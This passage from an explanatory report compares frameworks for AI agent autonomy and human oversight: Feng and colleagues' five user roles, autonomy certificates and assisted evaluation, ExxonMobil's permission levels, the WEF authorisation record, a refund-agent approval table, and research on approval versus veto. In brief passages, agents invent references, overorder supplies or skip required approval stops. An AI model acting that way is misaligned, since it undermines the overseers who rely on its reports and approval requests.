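The operators at Yokkaichi first typed in valve settings that the AI recommended and later watched it set the valves itself. Feng and colleagues at the University of Washington base their 2025 scale on changes like this in a person's job. The user is an operator at L1, a collaborator at L2, a consultant at L3, an approver at L4 and an observer at L5. These names describe the user's role, so the consultant at L3 is the person, not the agent.

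### One research report at five levels

Feng and colleagues illustrate the scale with an agent that can operate a computer, browse the web, run code and write documents. A user asks the agent for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022. The model, the tools and the request stay the same at every level.

| Level and user's role | Who plans | What the user can change | When the agent must ask |
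| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1, operator | The user | Everything | Before any action the user did not request |
| L2, collaborator | Both | The plan and the agent's work, which the user can also take over | When something blocks its share of the work |
| L3, consultant | The agent, after hearing the user's comments | Nothing directly, but the user can pause the agent and request changes | When it needs the user's expertise, preferences or passwords |
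| L4, approver | The agent | The list of actions that need approval, and any proposal the user rejects | When it cannot get past an obstacle, or before a consequential action |
| L5, observer | The agent | Nothing, but the user can shut the agent down | Never |

At L1, the user decides to read existing reports before turning to the data. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code during the analysis. The user judges which sources to trust. Feng and colleagues recommend this level for expert work in which mistakes have serious consequences.

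At L2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. On a research project, for example, the user assigns the reading to the agent and handles the hypotheses and data analysis, and both add their findings to a shared document. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells the user, who decides to skip it. The user can take over the agent's work at any point, for example if it starts inventing references.

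An L3 user may have no way to take over. If they want to postpone the data analysis until they have seen the research questions, they have to tell the agent, which then rewrites the plan. The agent also asks which parts of the literature to explore further and whether its references look reliable. The user can still influence the report a great deal, but only by commenting on it.

At L4, the agent shows its plan but doesn't wait for comments, and it chooses the datasets itself. It asks for a password when it reaches a login screen, and for an access key when an analysis tool requires one. Before writing the report, it asks the user to confirm that a casual document in bullet points will do, and offers other formats if the user says no. An L3 agent might instead ask what the user wants from the report.

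The L5 agent works around obstacles on its own, revises the report several times and delivers it. The user can read a log of its activity and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot send it comments. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They think one might be justified in a sealed simulation, or where the material is so complex that a user's corrections would make the result worse.

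The title "approver" is a little misleading, because an approver (L4) approves much less than an operator (L1). An operator has to request or approve everything the agent does, whereas an approver hears only about obstacles and consequential actions.

The scale also has no obvious place for a veto over a single action. A refund agent that pays at 5 p.m. unless the supervisor objects doesn't fit L4, because it doesn't wait for an answer. It doesn't fit L5 either, because the supervisor can stop one payment without shutting down the agent. Safin and Balta's version avoids this problem by letting the L5 observer intervene. So an "L5" agent might give the supervisor a veto or only an off-switch, depending on whose definition the seller uses.

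### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. For example, a developer could turn the L4 research agent into an L3 agent by making it wait for comments on its plan and consult the user as it works.

The argument is stronger for lowering autonomy than for raising it. A developer can make any agent ask more questions. A developer can also stop a weak agent from asking them, but on a difficult job the agent would then mostly produce bad reports, with nobody to catch the mistakes. Developers are free to choose any level, but they need to consider the agent's ability to choose well.

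Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency. Agency is the range of actions open to a system, and they formally define it as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only use a calculator has low agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs calculations in the background all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping for feedback has high agency and low autonomy.

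Safin and Balta object that companies in regulated fields cannot set an agent's autonomy and its range of actions independently. People have fewer chances to correct the mistakes of a more autonomous agent, so it needs a narrower range of actions. They consider it reasonable to let an agent monitor new legislation by itself if it can only read official sources and post briefings. An agent that files contracts without sign-off faces far greater technical and legal barriers. This objection limits the original argument but does not refute it, because a developer can still have separate controls for the two even if some combinations are unsafe or illegal.

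### The contrast with Morris and colleagues

*Defining AI Agents* explains that the 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues describes the AI's role instead of the user's, and that higher levels become available as AI improves. Morris and colleagues expected the fourth level, where the AI leads and a person gives feedback, to become likely once a general AI could match the top tenth of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks.

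| Level | The AI's role on the 2023 scale | The user's role on the 2025 scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Tool | Operator |
| 2 | Consultant | Collaborator |
| 3 | Collaborator | Consultant |
| 4 | Expert | Approver |
| 5 | Agent | Observer |

The two scales are easy to confuse because they share terms. In the 2023 scale, a "consultant" is an AI that helps when a person calls on it, but in the 2025 scale it is a person who advises the AI. The two scales also list "consultant" and "collaborator" in the opposite order.

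The two groups disagree less than this contrast suggests. Morris and colleagues wrote that capability makes a level of autonomy possible but does not determine which level people should use, and they gave reasons for sometimes using no AI at all. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) says they treat autonomy as a deployment choice separable from capability, which is close to Feng and colleagues' position. The two groups still differ, mainly on the lower levels. Feng and colleagues stress that a more capable model can improve an agent at every level, since even an L3 agent needs good judgment about what to ask and when.

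Anthropic provides some evidence that autonomy does not depend on capability alone. It measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. Half of these turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted at least about 25 minutes in early October 2025 and over 45 minutes by early January 2026. The increase was smooth, but if better models alone had caused it, turn length should have jumped at each release.

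Users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product could explain the smooth rise. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product jointly determine how much autonomy an agent exercises. That supports separating autonomy from capability, but it also means that the developer's design only partly determines autonomy, since users can turn off Claude Code's default approvals.

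### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. They suggest the issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, which evaluates AI systems, or a company. Other developers and agents could read an agent's certificate before working with it.

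To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent for private testing, along with an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent operates at a particular level and no higher. It is modeled on the safety case, in which a developer states what a system must achieve to count as safe, presents arguments and evidence that it does so, and specifies the conditions under which they hold.

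For the L3 research agent, the developer might promise that it always waits for comments on its plan, and submit records from 500 trial sessions as evidence. The certifier would then run its own tests. If the agent did not wait in some of them, the certifier would refuse the certificate and ask the developer to revise the agent, the case or both.

The certificate would apply only to one combination of model, prompts, tools and working environment. If the developer gave the research agent a database-editing tool, the agent might need approval in situations the original tests did not cover, so the developer would have to renew the certificate. Feng and colleagues expect renewal to be faster for minor updates, but a developer who changed the model every month would still need twelve renewals a year.

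Certificates could help people who combine agents from several developers. A group of L1 agents would all wait for instructions, while a group of L5 agents might hardly communicate and would be hard to steer. Certificates could also help safety testers decide what to focus on, such as long-term planning in an L4 or L5 agent, or how an L2 or L3 agent decides when to ask for feedback.

However, a lower level does not guarantee a lower risk. Feng and colleagues conclude that an L4 agent that can earn money after one simple approval poses similar risks to an L5 agent that can earn money by itself. A certificate would show that the L4 agent asks for approval, but not whether the user reads the request before agreeing.

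### Testing an agent with help available

A certifier needs some way to check the level that a developer claims, and a capability benchmark gives no information about the user's role. Feng and colleagues instead propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI stands by to help:

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks with no help. If its score reaches a chosen threshold, T, the evaluator places it at L5.
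2. If it falls short, it tries again with a helper who gives the kind of help an L4 user would, such as approvals and rejections. If that is not enough, the helper adds L3 advice in the next round, and so on down the scale.
3. Once the agent reaches T, the evaluator uses a record of the helper's involvement to assign a level.

In an invented example, an evaluator gives the research agent 50 questions and sets T at 80%, so the agent has to complete 40 acceptable reports.

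| Help available | Acceptable reports | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34 of 50 | 68% |
| Approvals, rejections and passwords | 43 of 50 | 86% |
| Advice and preferences as well | 47 of 50 | 94% |

The agent passes only once the helper can give approvals, so the evaluator places it at L4 and can skip the third round. But the result depends heavily on the threshold T. The same agent would be at L5 with a threshold of 65% and at L3 with a threshold of 90%. Feng and colleagues do not recommend a value. A fair comparison between two agents would need the same threshold and tasks.

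A deeper problem with using this test to assign levels is that the scale describes how much user involvement the developer designed the agent to have, while the test measures how much help the agent needs to succeed. Feng and colleagues first propose measuring the involvement an agent *requests*, but then describe the test as finding the minimum involvement it *needs*, which can be very different.

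For example, suppose the developer installs a better model that finds free sources instead of asking for passwords. The agent now completes 41 reports without help and moves up to L5. Its approval features are unchanged, and users can still require it to ask before certain actions. Its measured autonomy rises even though only its ability has improved.

A low-autonomy agent that must ask before every action creates the opposite problem. It would get stuck in the first round, where nobody answers. In the second round, a helper could agree to every request, and a capable agent would pass at L4. The evaluator could not detect this from the score alone, but might notice hundreds of requests in the record and assign a lower level.

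A weak agent that can't accept help might not get a level at all, because it would fail the first round and the helper could do nothing for it in later rounds. Judged by its design, though, it is at L5, because its user can only watch it or switch it off.

The test would still be useful for deciding how much autonomy to give an agent. In the invented example, it gives the developer a good reason not to let the agent work unsupervised. To check the design as well, a certifier could include 100 actions that require approval in a set of tasks and count how often the agent stops to ask for it. An agent that stopped only 93 times should not receive an L4 certificate, however good its reports were.

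Some researchers accept that they are measuring ability. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy as the most complex task it can complete alone above a set success rate. This method makes the tasks harder and gives no help, whereas an assisted evaluation keeps the tasks the same and adds help. A better model would tend to get a higher result with either method.

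### Deciding what is consequential

At L4, the user may never hear about actions that don't count as consequential. The user can list some consequential actions before the work starts, but the agent has to recognise the rest. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult and leave open how to do it reliably.

In the paper's example, the L4 agent asks the user to confirm the bullet points but chooses the datasets itself. A poor choice of data could reverse the report's conclusion, while the user could fix the format in a few minutes, so most economists would probably rather approve the data.

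A developer could require approval only for irreversible actions. Anthropic had its AI model, Claude, classify nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If a particular agent had the same rate, its approver would review about one action in 125, which would be manageable. However, the approver would not review the choice of dataset, because the user could rerun the analysis with different data once they noticed that something was wrong.

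It is also unclear who the "user" is in many workplaces. Feng and colleagues define the user as the person or AI that makes the initial request. In the refund example, this seems to be the customer with the cracked kettle, though the supervisor approves the payment. If the customer is the user, confirming that they want the money back might look like an L4 approval. The shop could avoid this by counting itself as the user, but it would still have to name the employee who approves refunds.

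The definition creates another problem when one agent works for another. If a planning agent asks a payment agent to issue a refund and then approves it, the payment agent has an approver and could be at L4, even if nobody at the shop has seen the request. The scale can describe how the two agents work together, but a company that wants human approval has to require it separately.

### Use and criticism in 2026

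The largest published application of the scale is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which uses the five levels to describe the autonomy of 30 widely used commercial agents. Feng is also one of the scale's creators. The researchers relied on public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers. They did not test how the agents behaved, so the levels they assigned are based on judgment rather than assisted evaluations.

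Ordinary chat assistants ranked between L1 and L3, because they usually carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message. Agents that operate a web browser mostly ranked at L4 or L5. Business platforms ranked at L1 or L2 while a customer was designing an agent, but the finished agent often ran at L3 to L5, starting work whenever an email arrived or a database changed.

Most of the agents covered a range of levels, such as L2 to L4 for ChatGPT Agent. Staufer and colleagues point out that people may not expect a chat window that usually answers questions to start taking actions on websites. Users would not learn of this possibility from a single level for the whole product. The Defense Science Board made a similar complaint about drones in 2012.

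The user's role can also change within a single job. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, it most often did so to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of cases), which treats the user as a consultant. It stopped to request missing passwords or access in 12% of cases and to get approval or confirmation in 11%, both typical reasons to contact an approver.

Staufer and colleagues also found a documented pause or stop control for 20 of the 30 agents. Four others could run autonomously but had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. The companies may have provided one without describing it publicly. Feng and colleagues consider an off-switch the one essential control at L5, so a customer should check for it before letting any of these agents work unattended. On some business platforms, the customer can only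 stop every agent at once or withdraw the agent from service.

Other researchers have adapted the five roles to particular fields, often to decide what an organisation should permit. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), which covers agents that analyse satellite images after disasters, treats autonomy as a design choice but requires evidence for each level. It concludes that current evidence supports only L1 and L2, partly because an agent can complete a flood map that is wrong.

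*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing scales, including this one, for sorting agents into a few classes by subjective judgment. It proposes a continuous score for each task, calculated from records of how often the agent is given work to do alone, consults someone or shares the work. A company could use the score to notice that an agent is gradually consulting people less, even if its official level has not changed.

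Trumpler and colleagues tried the score in a simulation of the "beer game", a classic exercise in which businesses along a supply chain order stock from one another. Autonomy had only a weak relationship with cost. Higher autonomy helped the businesses nearer the factory and harmed those nearer the customer. They take these results as a sign that autonomy is independent of capability. The evidence is fairly weak because costs in the game depend on what every business orders, and opposite effects at the two ends of the chain can partly cancel out.

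The score also loses Feng and colleagues' distinction between consultation and approval. Trumpler and colleagues count a request for approval as "consultation", along with requests for information or preferences. A refund agent would be consulting the supervisor both when it asked which courier the shop uses and when it held a £2,000 payment until she agreed. But she could ignore the courier question without giving up any control over the money.

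## Permission levels set by the deploying organisation

The outside certifier that Feng and colleagues propose would know how an agent behaved in tests, but not how much a particular shop can afford to lose on bad refunds. Three proposals from 2026 let the organisation that deploys the agent and is accountable for it set the level. In May, Safin and Balta of the Bavarian research institute fortiss published a design method for regulated work such as public administration, and the World Economic Forum published a template for authorising an agent in writing. Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil published a scale of permissions in July.

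### ExxonMobil's two ratings

Zheng and colleagues rate what an agent can do from C1 to C5. A C1 system recognises patterns or returns a result when somebody calls it, and a C2 system reasons well enough to advise. A C3 agent can complete a task that a person has defined, like a junior operator. A C4 agent can work out for itself how to reach a goal, and a C5 agent could run a whole operation.

A separate rating, the Allowed Autonomy Level, records what the company permits.

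| Level | The person's role | Scope of the agent's work | What a failure means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1, "hands on" | Does the work, calling the agent for each task | One local task | The error stays within one call, and the person who made the call corrects it |
| A2, "instructions on" | Asks for advice, then decides and acts | Decision support | Bad advice may lead to a worse human decision |
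| A3, "eyes on" | Supervises | A workflow | The agent has done something unwanted, though supervision and reversibility limit the harm |
| A4, "mind on" | Sets goals and limits, and handles exceptions | A system | Somebody probably designed or specified the system badly |
| A5, "mind off" | Sets policies | The organisation | The organisation delegated authority without adequate governance |

The capability rating limits the permission level, so a C3 agent can get A3 at most. Reviewers then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable. If it isn't, they consider a lower level, and if the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system. ExxonMobil already had a risk questionnaire and trained advisers for its other AI projects, and the new scale relies on them to judge the risk. A company without such a process would have to create one first.

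The ceiling is sometimes too strict. A simple program that refunds every order the courier has marked as lost would probably be C1, because it does no planning. That would limit it to A1, with a person starting each refund, even though a shop could reasonably let it run overnight.

The rule for A3 matters most to a supervisor because agents start to carry out whole workflows at that level. It requires that a person approve the action, that the action be reversible to a previous step, or that some other measure limit the harm if the agent acts without explicit approval. An A3 refund agent might therefore hold every payment until the supervisor agrees, or it might pay at once under a daily spending cap. A supervisor who knows only that the agent is "at A3" can't tell whether payments will wait for her approval. Elsewhere, Zheng and colleagues describe A3 agents more strictly, as supervised,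 interruptible *and* reversible.

At A4, people no longer approve individual actions, even irreversible ones. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

### A capable agent that may only advise

ExxonMobil's engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year from its unconventional oil and gas operations. The reports include free-text job logs, inspection records and drawings. The company built a group of AI agents to help. The agents search databases and operating procedures, interpret drawings, check sensor data for signs of failure and calculate what size of equipment a well needs.

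Zheng and colleagues rate this system C3, because it can plan and use tools to finish an analysis that an engineer has requested. The ceiling is therefore A3, but the company permits only A2. The system presents its findings, and engineers make every consequential decision and carry it out. There are three reasons for the lower level:

- The company has no independent record against which to check the system's answers.
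- Interpreting the reports often takes engineering judgment that nobody has written down.
- Many of the actions are irreversible. Nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

At A2, a mistake is a flawed recommendation that an engineer may catch. The engineer is more likely to catch it by checking the original reports, but the system was built because there are so many of them.

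The drilling-data agent, which launches repair jobs, has more freedom. Each of its component agents is C3, but together they can complete a whole repair, so Zheng and colleagues rate the system C4. It runs at A3 because staff can check its output against the true data and reverse its repairs.

Zheng and colleagues write that these two deployments show the framework is effective. They publish no error rates, incidents or comparison with projects reviewed another way, so the cases only show that the company can use the scale to describe its decisions. Future work will have to establish whether different reviewers reach the same conclusion about similar systems, which is one of the scale's aims.

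### Why approval does not make an action reversible

Safin and Balta take their five autonomy levels from Feng and colleagues' user roles and add five levels of agency, or reach. The refund examples here are invented.

| Agency level | What the agent can reach | In the refund example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Only the material it receives | Summarises a complaint that the supervisor pastes in |
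| 2 | Safe local tools | Checks a claim form for missing fields |
| 3 | Outside sources, without changing them | Looks up the courier's record |
| 4 | Outside records, with changes that are cheap to undo | Saves a draft refund |
| 5 | Outside records, with changes that are costly to undo | Pays the refund |

Whether an action is level 4 or level 5 depends on how the tool works and how hard the result is to undo in practice. The autonomy level separately covers whether a person must approve the action. This separation is useful because approval makes a wrong payment less likely, while reversibility makes it easier to correct. ExxonMobil's rule for A3 accepts either safeguard, whereas Safin and Balta would still class the approved payment as level 5.

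Reversibility is harder to judge than the table suggests, even in the two examples that Safin and Balta work through. In one, an agent at a public-sector organisation reads incoming documents and emails each to the responsible unit. They class sending the email as reversible, and add that a human recipient provides a natural check on mistakes. A clerk can forward a misdirected invoice in a minute, but once the clerk has read a misdirected medical letter, forwarding it does not restore the person's privacy.

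In the other example, an agent turns the written criteria of public funding programmes into rules that a computer can apply to applicants. Safin and Balta place this at agency level 4, which is for reversible changes, but later refer to "the risk of irreversible rule generation". Both descriptions make sense, because a faulty rule is easy to correct, but an applicant it wrongly excluded may have missed the deadline by then. Anyone classifying an action therefore has to decide which of its later effects to count.

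### Fencing, staging and escalation

Safin and Balta describe six design tactics for changing how much an agent can do or how much it does alone. One of these, "tool fencing", builds a limit into the tool, so that it applies whatever the agent decides. For example, the shop's payment software could reject any refund above £30 that the supervisor hasn't approved.

In October 2026, NIST similarly recommended keeping what an agent is permitted to do separate from what it decides to try. This is one of the ten principles reported in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

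"Write staging" makes the agent save its action as a draft before it takes effect. For example, a pending refund is at agency level 4 because the shop can still delete it, and it reaches level 5 only when it is released. The shop still has to choose what releases it. If a supervisor has to release the refund, she has an approval right. If a timer releases it at 5 p.m. unless she cancels it first, she has a veto.

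"Escalation" lets the agent work alone until it decides to ask a person, for example because it has little confidence in its answer. The designers of the document-sorting project considered pausing before every email so that an expert could confirm the destination. As the sorting became more accurate, they left this pause out of the working system and had the agent refer only low-confidence items to an expert. Safin and Balta do not publish the accuracy or the confidence threshold, so outsiders can't judge whether the change was justified. Escalation also doesn't catch mistakes the agent is confident about, so those emails are sent without review.

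Handing a task from an AI to a person can be the right decision and still come too late. Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* describes a 17-day experiment in August 2024 at Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace. The experiment randomly assigned 302 customer-service workers to supervise an AI agent on suitable chats and handle the rest themselves, while 345 others handled every chat. When an algorithm flagged an AI chat that seemed likely to fail, a worker took over.

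Workers preserved the quality of service when the AI had reached a technical limit, but results were generally bad when the customer was already frustrated or sceptical. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, thinks workers also put less effort into chats they expected to go badly. The study randomly assigned workers to supervise the AI, but it did not randomise which customers got angry, so the bad results may partly reflect that angry customers are hard to please whoever answers them. Even so, the result is a good reason to let customers ask for a person at the start.

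Safin and Balta give examples of how a designer might combine the tactics, but they did not measure whether combining them reduced errors. They leave testing of their method to future work.

### A written authorisation for each use

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), produced with the consultancy Capgemini, introduces the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), a record that authorises an agent to act in one workflow. Duet (2026) explains in *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* that the same agent can have different ACAPs for different work. A shop might let its agent pay small refunds alone but require approval for every order it places with a supplier.

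The record has seven sections, lettered A to G:

- **A:** the agent's identity, purpose and boundaries
- **B:** the workflow, users, systems, data and countries involved
- **C:** what the agent may do, may do under conditions, and may not do
- **D:** the technical controls that enforce those limits
- **E:** the test results needed for release and for any increase in authority
- **F:** monitoring, incidents and a log of changes
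- **G:** signatures and dates for review

Section C includes a register of "consequential events", meaning those with a significant legal, financial, safety or similar effect. For each one, the organisation records why it matters, whether it is reversible, what check it must pass, who approves it and where to escalate problems.

The deployment owner, who answers for the agent's results in the workflow, and the accountable risk owner must both approve the draft before the technical team builds the controls. At the shop, these two people might be the head of customer service and the finance director. Both sign again before the agent goes live, along with security or compliance staff if the level of risk requires it.

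The World Economic Forum wants organisations to enforce the record by backing every limit with a technical control, giving the agent access only to the tools it needs, and testing whether staff can pause it, revoke its access and reverse its work. It does not allow another AI to be the only safeguard on a critical limit. However, a required check can be a fixed software rule instead of a person, so an ACAP may contain many "checkpoints" without giving anyone an approval right.

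The World Economic Forum also has a sensible rule for agents that give each other work. The agent receiving a task may do only what both agents have permission to do. If a planning agent may spend £30 and a payment agent may spend £500, the planning agent cannot get a £500 refund by asking the payment agent for one.

Besides scheduled reviews, several events require the organisation to authorise the agent again:

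- a change in its scope, tools, authority or working context
- an incident
- drift, meaning a gradual change in its behaviour
- a change in its risk rating

Any increase in an agent's authority needs new evidence and new signatures. The organisation can also reduce that authority. When it retires the agent, it must cancel the agent's access and give its tasks to a person or another system.

Duet, who works at the World Economic Forum, illustrates the need for such a record with two experiments by the start-up Andon Labs. An AI agent called Mona ran a café in Stockholm and ordered large quantities of supplies that didn't match its own menu. Another agent, Luna, ran a shop in San Francisco and struggled to match prices to demand. Duet attributes the failures partly to unclear boundaries and too little oversight. Authorisation can limit the damage from an agent's bad judgment, but it doesn't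 improve that judgment. A spending limit would have made Mona's order smaller without making it match the menu, and Luna could have chosen poor prices within any permitted range.

The ACAP is based on working-group meetings, workshops and interviews, and the World Economic Forum reports no trial of it. Its intended outcomes include faster deployment and lower risk, but no one has measured whether it achieves them.

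### An authority table for the refund agent

The register of consequential events lists nearly everything a supervisor needs to know. It omits how long the approver has to respond and what happens if nobody does, although the World Economic Forum recommends time limits elsewhere in its playbook. This table adds both for the refund agent, with invented figures.

| Action | Limit | Approver | Time to respond | If nobody answers |
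| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay a small refund | £30 each and £2,000 a day in total | None | None | The agent pays and logs the payment |
| Pay a larger refund, or any refund once the daily total is used up | £200 each | Supervisor | 4 working hours | The payment waits and the request goes to the shop manager |
| Pay a refund above £200 | None | Shop manager | 1 working day | The payment waits and the finance director gets an alert |
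| Send a replacement | One item, worth up to £100 | None, but the supervisor has a veto | Until 5 p.m. | The replacement goes out |
| Refuse a refund | Any amount | Supervisor | 1 working day | The claim stays open and goes to the shop manager |
| Change the refund policy | Not allowed | Not applicable | Not applicable | The software blocks the attempt |

A £60 refund for the cracked kettle goes to the supervisor. If the request arrives at 10 a.m. and she hasn't answered by 2 p.m., it passes to the manager. If the manager is away too, the customer keeps waiting, so the shop needs someone on duty who can answer. The daily limit on total refunds would let a faulty agent pay 100 false claims of £20 before the next one went to the supervisor.

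Refusals need approval because a wrong refusal can break the law. The CMA points out that different statutory rights apply when goods are faulty and when customers change their minds, and it tells businesses to check that the agent's decisions reflect the difference. An agent that treated a claim for a cracked kettle as a change of mind might reject it as too late.

With the table, the company also doesn't have to give the agent a single level. The first row could be A3 if the daily total counts as limiting the harm, or A4 if it doesn't, but the supervisor's rights are the same either way. Liu and colleagues instead combine twelve scores, including one for reversibility, into a risk tier for the whole agent. One high score is enough for the top tier, so an agent with full authority to make payments would be placed there whether its limit was £30 or £3,000. The tier may help a company decide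 how thoroughly to inspect the agent, but not which refunds should wait for approval.

There is also a legal reason to list actions one by one. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a provider's basic compliance task is to list every external action the agent can take, because different actions trigger different laws. A shop that builds its own agent could start its table from that list.

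The table works only inside systems that the shop controls. In November 2026, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank assessed whether government services could check an agent's authority, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*. She rated the means of confirming who approved an action as strong, but said the means of confirming that a specific action falls within the agent's authority were still "to be built". If the shop's agent filed a tax form, the tax office would generally have no standard way to check that the shop had allowed it.

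### Who decides and who gets asked

| | Allowed Autonomy Level | Autonomy and agency levels | ACAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the level | The company, through its AI risk review | The system's designers, within legal limits | The deployment owner and the risk owner |
| Who may change it | The company, with no role named | The designers, with no role named | The same two owners, with new evidence for any increase |
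| Are affected workers consulted? | No requirement | No requirement | Recommended from the outset, but they have no signature |
| Evaluation | None; two company cases | None; two worked examples | None |

The ACAP is the clearest about who is accountable for the agent. Zheng and colleagues explain how failures change as autonomy rises and make the organisation accountable at level A5, but they don't name the person who must explain a bad repair job. The Manifesto for industrial AI names three managers who must approve an increase in autonomy.

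Only the World Economic Forum says much about the people who will work with the agent. It recommends involving specialists, users and supervisors from the start to help define acceptable performance and the cases that need human review. It also suggests that workers should share in the gains, for instance through recognition or better roles. But it recommends involving people partly because those who take part are more likely to champion the agent. None of the conditions for going live requires workers' agreement, and an organisation could complete all seven sections without asking anyone whose job will change.

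In the document-sorting project, the designers modelled the agents' work on how experts read and classified documents, but Safin and Balta do not report asking those experts whether they wanted to hand the work over or keep the final check. Zheng and colleagues cite risk as the reason ExxonMobil's system only advises. They do not report the engineers' views, though the engineers may well prefer that level.

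Letting the organisation set the level makes sense because it knows its own customers, equipment and finances. But managers who hope to save money then decide how much checking the agent needs. Requiring the risk owner's signature restrains them somewhat, though the risk owner works for the same organisation. The shop could add another check by having each approver sign their own rows of the authority table. A supervisor who spends every Monday in the warehouse could then object before the shop promised customers an answer within four hours.

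## What human approval achieves in practice

A rule that sends refunds above £30 to a supervisor protects the shop only if she rejects the refunds that shouldn't be paid. The middle levels of most scales, including level 5 of the 1978 scale and the "approver" level of Feng and colleagues, depend on a person to make this kind of check. Researchers were testing how well people do this long before AI agents existed, and some of the older evidence comes from aviation.

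### Pilots who had to consent

Human-factors researchers call an approval arrangement "management by consent" and a veto arrangement "management by exception". Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested consent with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight descents, each with a different conflict, while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). In some descents the clearances had incompatible goals, and in others the aircraft's automatic systems carried out a clearance inappropriately.

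The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. A supervisor could make the same mistake with the cracked kettle. If the agent proposes refunding £60 and closing the customer's account, she may check the refund amount, find it correct and approve both actions.

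Pilots still like having the right to approve. In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred consent to a veto or full automation, and most often gave control as the reason. They moved towards a veto when time was short, the workload was high or the task was less critical. Olson and Sarter found that approval also worked worse under time pressure.

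### Approval compared with a veto

Sheridan later helped test four levels of his own scale on simulated drones. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), 12 people, most with military training, each supervised four drones attacking 19 targets in 30 minutes. Three people worked at each level, and everyone did one session with few changes of plan and one with many.

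| Level on the 1978 scale | What the software did | Who fired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Listed the schedule in a table | The operator |
| 2 | Drew the schedule as a coloured timeline | The operator |
| 4 | Drew the timeline, marked busy periods and recommended delays | The operator |
| 6 | Drew the timeline and gave up to 30 seconds' notice before arming or firing | The computer, unless the operator vetoed it |

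The drones spent the least time waiting for attention at level 6, where operators had a veto. In the busier session, the level 6 group also scored significantly higher than the level 4 group, though not significantly higher than the other two. Level 4 did badly because it highlighted predicted busy periods, which led operators to try to rearrange the whole schedule when they had more urgent drone tasks to handle.

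Mitchell and colleagues' results don't support the warning in their summary that the veto group destroyed more targets that it should have spared. Operators made eight such errors in all, and the differences between levels were far from significant (p = 0.878). With three people per level, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference.

None of the four levels is a true approval level, because the operator personally gave every firing command below level 6. Mitchell and colleagues cite a closer comparison by Ruff and colleagues, in which people supervising several drones performed better with approval than with a veto or manual control. The two experiments used different tasks and displays, so they don't establish whether approval or a veto protects better.

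A person with a veto also has to decide when to use it. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied this decision with working controllers, pilots and dispatchers. They used a proposed system in which aircraft would choose more of their own flight paths and controllers would handle the exceptions. A controller who steps in early may divert an aircraft that was about to correct itself, while one who waits to be sure may have no time left to act.

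### When the automation breaks down

A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues is much broader, combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Even Jamieson and Skraaning, who want to abandon the levels, call its criteria for choosing studies reasonable. For each outcome, the researchers calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if the outcome always rises with more automation and −1 if it always falls.

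| Outcome | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when it breaks down and a person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped while it worked, but people coped worse when it failed. Five experiments suggested that people lost awareness, four found no effect on awareness and two found an improvement.

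The trade-off was steepest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. An agent that submits a refund for approval has crossed it, because the agent has already chosen the refund. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose the action themselves stay more aware of the situation, which would favour having the agent list the facts and the supervisor choose the remedy.

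That −0.90 rests on little evidence, though. Six experiments crossed the boundary, but the correlations published for the individual experiments imply that only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown. Taking over a failed system by hand is also a different task from spotting one bad proposal among many good ones.

The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning go further, arguing that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so nobody can deduce from laboratory results how a control room will behave. The general pattern is still plausible enough that a plant should have its operators practise taking over, but the size of the effect in any particular plant is unknown.

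### People and AI against the better of the two

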